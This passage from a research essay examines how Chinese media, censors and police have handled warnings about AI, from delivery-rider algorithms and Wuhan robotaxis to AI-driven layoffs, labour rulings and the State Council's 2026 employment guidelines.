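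Editors have an obvious reason to print such stories, which show China's main rival in AI divided and held back by its own citizens. The subtitle of *美国真的“All in AI”了吗？* (焦, 2026) refers to the "social tearing" behind America's technological sprint. China Daily's *AI data centers face growing backlash in US* (2026) reported the same conflict to foreign readers in English. State critique theory and collective action theory therefore explain the coverage equally well. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to find an article that made the same complaints about data centres in China. The commentary in *Science and Technology Daily* doesn't do this.

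Marches about the danger of AI itself seem to get less attention. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that their chief executives support a pause in developing advanced AI, according to the organiser, PauseAI (2026). Hunter (2026) reported in *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* that hundreds marched to the offices of three AI companies in the city that July. A brief search in Chinese found no mainland report of either march.

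Editors may have avoided these marches because a pause would also affect Chinese companies. But 300 marchers in London are barely newsworthy even in Britain, and a few searches could easily miss a short report. Chinese media have covered proposals to restrain AI on other occasions. Duff describes a widely reprinted Chinese commentary on an event that the US senator Bernie Sanders held with two leading Chinese academics in April 2026. The commentary stressed Sanders's fear of human extinction and the proposal for an international treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements.

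### Posts that were gone before anyone looked

All of these studies describe material that was still online when researchers looked for it. This creates survivor bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain.

Lai and colleagues' figure for existential risk shows how large the error could be. About 62 percent of the visible posts were negative, which is consistent with censors having deleted none of the warnings or nearly a third of them. If users wrote 100 posts, 62 of them negative, and censors deleted none, the researchers would find 62 percent. If users instead wrote 70 negative posts and 30 others, and censors deleted 21 of the negative ones, 49 of the remaining 79 posts would be negative, which is also 62 percent.

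Survivorship bias can also make deletion look like self-censorship. Suppose 100 people in China summarize Amodei's essay, and 30 of them include the passage about the Party. Censors then delete 20 of those 30 summaries. A researcher who searches a month later finds 80 summaries, ten of which include the passage, and concludes that seven in eight writers left it out, when only seven in ten did.

This second error affects which theory the evidence supports. If censors deleted franker versions, that would directly support state critique theory, but if writers removed the passages on China themselves, the evidence shows only what they feared. The error could affect the figure of 43 percent for all of Duff's sources. It does not affect the nearly complete translation on Wall Street News, because readers can see that the paragraph is missing from a text that survived.

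The researchers who studied *AI 2027* began within days of its publication, but most deletions on Weibo happen within 24 hours, so they might still have missed deleted posts. They might also have missed posts that used code words such as "East Big". The shortage of visible dissent, which a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary also describes, hampers researchers as well as censorship software.

No published study seems to have tracked deleted posts about AI risk, and a brief search of research papers and the web found none. Researchers could study these deletions when the next widely read Western essay warns about AI and criticizes China. They could save every Chinese article about the essay in the first few hours, note which ones included the criticism, and check a week later which had disappeared. Because all the articles would be about the same essay, the subject of AI would be unlikely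 to explain a higher deletion rate among those that included the criticism.

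## Reported cases: robotaxis, delivery algorithms and AI layoffs

News reports of individual cases sometimes show whether police arrested an author or officials changed a policy, which counts of deleted posts don't show. In three such cases, people in China warned about harm to workers from automated systems: the software that directs food-delivery riders, the driverless taxis in Wuhan, and the AI tools that replaced office staff in 2026.

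### A magazine investigates delivery software

On 8 September 2020, the monthly magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", a long investigation into how the delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me used algorithms to manage their riders. Beijing Review's *How can food delivery people's working conditions be improved?* (2020) summarizes the findings. The software set ever shorter delivery times, sent riders along footpaths and against traffic, and penalized them if a meal was even one second late. It also ranked riders by punctuality, which affected how much work they got. Riders broke traffic rules to keep up, and the resulting accidents regularly injured or killed riders and other people.

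The article warned about AI's effect on working conditions rather than job loss. It spread quickly, and the left-wing journal Chuang (2020), which translated it into English, reported 3.16 million views through the original Weibo link alone.

The companies responded within two days, according to Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020). Meituan apologized and promised riders eight more minutes per delivery, lower penalties, and extra time in dangerous weather. Ele.me added a function that let customers give their rider another five or ten minutes.

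The government took longer. State media criticized the platforms, and in summer 2021 officials issued two sets of rules, as ChinaTalk describes. One directed platforms to base delivery times on a "moderate" algorithm instead of the strictest one and to ensure that riders earned at least the minimum wage. The other required companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the authorities. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*, which translates the delivery rules, presents the *Renwu* article as background to them. But the rules came ten months after the article, when the government was tightening its control of large technology companies in general, so it might have written similar rules anyway.

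This fits Lorentzen's theory that rulers tolerate reporting that exposes problems they can fix. The article blamed two companies and didn't call on anyone to gather. The magazine also belonged to a state-owned publisher, and *Beijing Review*, a state weekly, discussed the findings within three weeks.

The case fits less well with Fu and Tai's finding that specific details make deletion more likely, since the article was full of them. It shows that naming a large company doesn't always get a warning deleted, though one popular article can't refute an average.

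### The rider who organized the others

Two weeks after the article appeared, China Labour Bulletin published *Food delivery workers need a trade union to push for real change* (2020). Chen Guojiang, a rider in Beijing, was already building something close to a union.

*China: Immediately release Frontline Delivery Worker Chen Guojiang*, by the rights group Chinese Human Rights Defenders, reports that Chen had become a rider in 2019 after his restaurant failed. Police detained him for 26 days after an early strike. According to Global Voices' *China pledges to improve conditions of delivery workers* (2021), he started a riders' coalition in December 2019, and by 2021 it had 16 WeChat groups with 14,000 members. The coalition gave riders free legal advice, mediated disputes, and helped with motorbike repairs and insurance claims. Chen also posted videos on Douyin. In one that Feng (2021) quoted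 on the US radio network NPR, he complained that platforms treated riders "like cogs in the machine".

In February 2021, Ele.me offered riders a bonus for working over the Lunar New Year. Chen posted a video showing how the app stopped sending orders to riders who were about to reach their target. He also called on riders to boycott companies that withheld bonuses.

According to Labor Notes' *China: Leader of Delivery Riders Alliance Detained*, on 25 February Beijing police raided the apartment Chen shared with other riders and detained him and four of them. The police released two of the four after questioning. A campaign page, *Support Chinese Delivery Worker Organizer Mengzhu* (2021), reports that state security officers also harassed his supporters.

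Chen did not see a lawyer for nearly a month. In the meantime, his father posted an open letter and an appeal for money on WeChat, as China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery worker activist accused of “picking quarrels”* (2021) describes. WeChat's filters evidently let the letter through at first, but that doesn't show how long it stayed up.

The authorities charged Chen with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence they often use against activists, which carries up to five years in prison. Guo reports in *The detained delivery worker exposing the plight of China's couriers* that they also accused him of credit card fraud. They seem to have released him in January 2022, after about 11 months, though CECC's *Worker Rights* (2022), a report by a US congressional commission, does not establish the terms of his release.

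### Same complaint, different outcomes

The article and Chen's campaign are the closest these cases come to a comparison of criticism with organizing. They appeared less than six months apart and made similar complaints about the same industry. But they also differed in several other ways:

| | *Renwu* article | Chen Guojiang |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Journalists at a state-owned magazine | A rider with no institution behind him |
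| Audience | Mostly the general public | Mostly riders, who could stop work together |
| Request to readers | None to gather or stop work | Boycott companies that withhold bonuses |
| Earlier trouble | Not a factor | 26 days in detention after a strike |
| Timing | September 2020 | Shortly before the national parliament's annual session in March 2021 |
| Other accusations | None | Credit card fraud |
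| Known outcome | Millions of views, then new rules | About 11 months in detention |

Any of these differences might have contributed to Chen's detention. An unknown rider who published *Renwu*'s findings might have got into trouble even without organizing anyone, and a state-owned magazine would not have called a strike.

Chen's own history is better evidence because it involves only one author. He criticized the platforms in public for more than a year between his two detentions, and discussed the first one on a podcast in September 2020. Both detentions came after he tried to organize riders, once for a strike and once for a boycott. This suggests that police objected more to the organizing than to the complaints. But he also ran the chat groups throughout that year, so police tolerated some organizing. They may have acted in February 2021 because the network had grown or because the parliamentary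 session was close.

State critique theory doesn't easily explain the case. Chen criticized companies rather than the state, and he asked the government to regulate his industry more, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chen Guojiang "Mengzhu"*. Collective action theory fits better, since he had organized people before and was trying to do so again. But that theory is about what censors delete. Police can detain someone without asking a platform to remove any videos, so the arrest doesn't show what happened to Chen's posts.

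Riders kept organizing after Chen's arrest. Global Voices reports that some held small strikes in Linyi, Shenzhen and Tongxiang in March 2021 after Meituan cut its delivery fees.

### Robotaxis in Wuhan

In July 2024, a much larger audience discussed whether AI would take drivers' jobs. Baidu was running about 400 driverless taxis in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. A 10-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan for an ordinary ride-hailing car. On 7 July one of the taxis hit a pedestrian, and videos of the person lying in the road were trending within hours. Baidu called it a mild collision and said the pedestrian had been jaywalking, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*.

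The discussion soon moved from safety to jobs. Reuters' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers* reports that the subject rose to the top of social media searches. One hashtag was about whether driverless cars were stealing taxi drivers' livelihoods. Under the CAC's 2020 provisions, platforms must keep "adverse" content off their trending lists, so they apparently didn't consider a question about job losses adverse.

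Drivers also complained to a foreign news agency under their own names. Liu Yi, who started driving for a ride-hailing service when construction slowed, predicted that "everyone will go hungry". Wang Guoqiang, 63, asked what would be left for the poorest workers if robotaxis destroyed their industry.

Wuhan officials responded to what they called "rumours" by telling Chinese media that the local taxi trade was "relatively stable" and that the city had only 400 robotaxis, not the 1,000 that many people online had claimed. Those people may have confused the current number with Baidu's announced plan to have 1,000 cars in the city by the end of the year.

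The difference between 400 and 1,000 robotaxis mattered to drivers. By the authorities' figures, a robotaxi completed up to 20 trips a day and a ride-hailing driver averaged 13.2. At those rates, 400 robotaxis could do the work of about 600 drivers, and 1,000 the work of about 1,500. Officials had called the higher number a rumour, which gave platforms an excuse to delete it. But unlike the salt rumour of 2011, it doesn't seem to have caused crowds to gather.

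Wuhan residents had been complaining for months that robotaxis were slow and blocked traffic. Sixth Tone's *In Wuhan, Robotaxis Put China's Self-Driving Ambitions to the Test* describes a surge of complaints on a government website, some asking the authorities to ban robotaxis during rush hour. Such complaints are a form of invited criticism, which Gueorguiev and Malesky argue is safer than other kinds. Baidu dismissed some as "malicious". The CAC's 2026 campaign against "malicious hyping" has since given companies an official category to cite when they want criticism removed.

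Neither Reuters nor Sixth Tone mentions any deleted posts, punished users or protests by drivers. This is only weak evidence that there were none, since their reporters described what people could see and were not tracking deletions. Sixth Tone is also state-owned and might not report censorship it knew about.

Even so, a warning about AI and jobs reached a national audience, which most of the theories did not have to predict. Under collective action theory, a burst of posts like this one should survive as long as nobody gathers. State critique theory is also consistent with this if users blamed Baidu more than the officials who had licensed the cars.

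Despite the complaints, Guangzhou announced in August that it would open roads across the city to self-driving trials. Some economists told Reuters that the government might slow the rollout because so many people drove for a living. China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers, up from 4.4 million two years earlier.

### Layoffs without announcements

By 2026, office workers were losing jobs to AI too, often without any public notice. A 26-year-old contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou described one case in Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026). Her employer had ordered staff to use AI tools, including an agent called OpenClaw, and in March it quietly began dismissing contractors. She said the company could basically fire people once they had entered all their working routines into OpenClaw. She did not know how many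 it had dismissed.

Companies have a legal reason to keep layoffs small. According to The Next Web, an employer needs government approval to dismiss more than 10 percent of its staff. If 50 companies with 1,000 employees each dismissed 80 people apiece, they would cut 4,000 jobs in total, and none would need approval.

Small job cuts also keep information scattered, even without censorship. Each dismissed worker knows about one office, and a journalist who wants a total has to find people in all 50. The Hangzhou contractor asked Reuters not to print her full name or her company's because the subject was sensitive. She may have feared her employer more than the state, but either fear would keep the company's name out of public discussion.

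Other workers speak more freely. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. He gave his full name and posed for photographs for an Associated Press story. He now makes short videos about ordinary people's lives. But his message isn't hostile to AI, and he thinks people have to use it because everyone else does, even if it turns out to be a disaster.

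### Courts side with dismissed workers

Chinese authorities have themselves publicized some AI layoffs that workers successfully challenged. In December 2025, Beijing's labour bureau described how a mapping company had dismissed an employee because AI now did the job. The company argued that AI had caused a "material change" in circumstances, which can justify ending a contract. The arbitrator disagreed because such a change must be unforeseeable, like a natural disaster or a new policy, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay the employee 791,815 yuan, or about $114,000. State media praised the decision as a benchmark that would reassure workers.

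Another case came from a court in Hangzhou in April 2026. *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) describes an employee named Zhou who checked the answers of large language models. When an AI system took over this work, the company demoted Zhou and cut his pay by 40 percent, then dismissed him when he refused the new job. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and published an article about the case.

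Zhihu users were sceptical about the Beijing decision. Some pointed out that few workers would go through arbitration, partly because a record of it might put off future employers. A company that withheld severance pay saved the money if the worker didn't go to arbitration, and otherwise usually had to pay only what it already owed. Another user wrote sarcastically that their company had to take on hundreds of graduates it didn't need and that most were gone within a year. This is close to criticism of the state, because many local governments press state-owned companies to hire graduates.

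Experts published similar doubts. In *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a commentary on Huxiu, Zhang Ying wrote that the rulings do little about gradual job cuts. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, the job still exists, and the employer can dismiss the other seven for poor performance or as part of a reorganization. The rulings also don't help freelancers. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half.

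### The union newspaper and the State Council

The official trade union newspaper, *Workers' Daily*, went further than the courts in June 2026. In an editorial, it asked how China could build a strong "dam" to protect workers' rights from the wave of AI. It argued that companies should be cautious about adopting AI only to cut staff, and that the market alone should not decide the matter. It also objected to what it called "distilling", in which companies use employees' expertise to train the AI that then replaces them. The Next Web attributes the forecast of 70 million displaced workers to the bank Citigroup, so the newspaper was probably not its original source.

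On 23 October 2026, the State Council published guidelines on AI and employment. It asks for prudence in labour-intensive industries and wants AI to go first to dangerous jobs and those that companies struggle to fill, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). It also encourages companies to warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) adds that officials will set up a way to assess the risk to jobs. The Chinese text, which Yicai printed in full, also puts AI under the government's existing arrangements for preventing mass unemployment.

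Some of these ideas had come from insiders. In March 2025, Liu Qingfeng, head of the AI company iFlytek and a member of the national parliament, proposed a grace period of 6 to 12 months before AI layoffs. The guidelines encourage companies to try a similar "unemployment buffer period". A senior official of the trade union federation had pointed to tougher measures abroad, such as a rule against replacing more than 30 percent of the workers in any one position. The State Council did not adopt that limit.

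In a commentary published five days after the guidelines appeared, Zhang criticized them for imposing no penalties and not defining what counts as a large impact on employment. Zhang also cited the online retailer JD.com, which plans to retrain 700,000 manual workers but expects robot maintenance to provide only about 10,000 jobs. Other Chinese experts have been harsher. According to Farquharson, one warned that social security reforms could take 10 to 20 years, and that falling prices might be entrenched by then.

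So people can publicly criticize a new national policy on AI, at least when they write as experts and suggest improvements. State critique theory predicts more trouble for them. Shao's theory fits better, because they complained about results and didn't question who should rule. The government may also have wanted their advice, since the guidelines call for more research on how AI affects employment.

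The guidelines also include a brief instruction to officials on public opinion, which is to strengthen "publicity and guidance" and create a favourable atmosphere for finding work and starting businesses. Global Times accordingly put job creation before displacement in its headline, *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026).

Under the guidelines, government departments will also share figures on AI and jobs and carry out a special survey, but there is no commitment to publish the results. When youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in mid-2023, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months and then changed how it was calculated, as Lorentzen's model would predict. If the survey finds heavy job losses, the authorities may likewise withhold the total while letting newspapers keep printing individual stories.

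### How worried people are

If few people in China fear AI, there may be few angry posts for censors to delete. The evidence on how many people fear it is poor. In October, *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security* (Wong, 2026) reported that anxiety about automation was quickly overtaking concern for the environment. The survey behind this claim was not found, so it is unclear whom the researchers asked or how they worded the questions.

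Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum in Beijing, however, told the Associated Press that there seemed to be far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere. Many people who feared for their jobs, or had already left them, were eager to start businesses using AI.

Public enthusiasm is hard to interpret in a country where the regulator campaigns against pessimism. But some workers seem resigned rather than afraid to speak. A veteran driver in Wuhan told Sixth Tone that complaining about robotaxis was pointless because nobody could stop technological progress. People who think this way have little reason to organize, whether or not censors would let them. We therefore can't assume that censorship explains why there is so little visible protest against AI.

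### How far the cases fit the predictions

All the theories predicted that warnings about jobs would mostly escape censorship, and in these cases they did. Job losses became the top subject on social media, and official newspapers discussed them. Even a spokesperson for the AI company DeepSeek told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI would eventually replace most human jobs and that AI companies should warn the public which jobs would go first.

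Lorentzen's model implies that censors become stricter when unemployment is high. Youth unemployment reached 18.9 percent in August 2025, yet official newspapers wrote more bluntly about AI and jobs in the following year. This appears to conflict with the model, but most of the articles contained forecasts and proposals rather than counts of lost jobs. To test the model more fairly, researchers would have to count stories about real layoffs, including any that censors removed.

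Almost all the evidence on calls to organize comes from Chen's case, which supports the prediction that organizers face punishment even if they blame only companies. But Chen was protesting about bonuses, and neither the Wuhan reports nor the accounts of the court cases describe workers gathering to protest against AI. Predictions about how censors would treat posts about such a gathering therefore still rest on older protests, such as the Hangzhou taxi strike of 2012.

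We also know about these cases only because they attracted attention. Reporters seldom hear of complaints that platforms delete within minutes, which again makes censorship look milder than it is. Coverage of organizers can instead make repression look harsher than it is. If 20 riders start groups to demand better pay and police detain one of them, newspapers will probably write about that rider and ignore the other 19. Readers may then conclude that organizing nearly always leads to detention.
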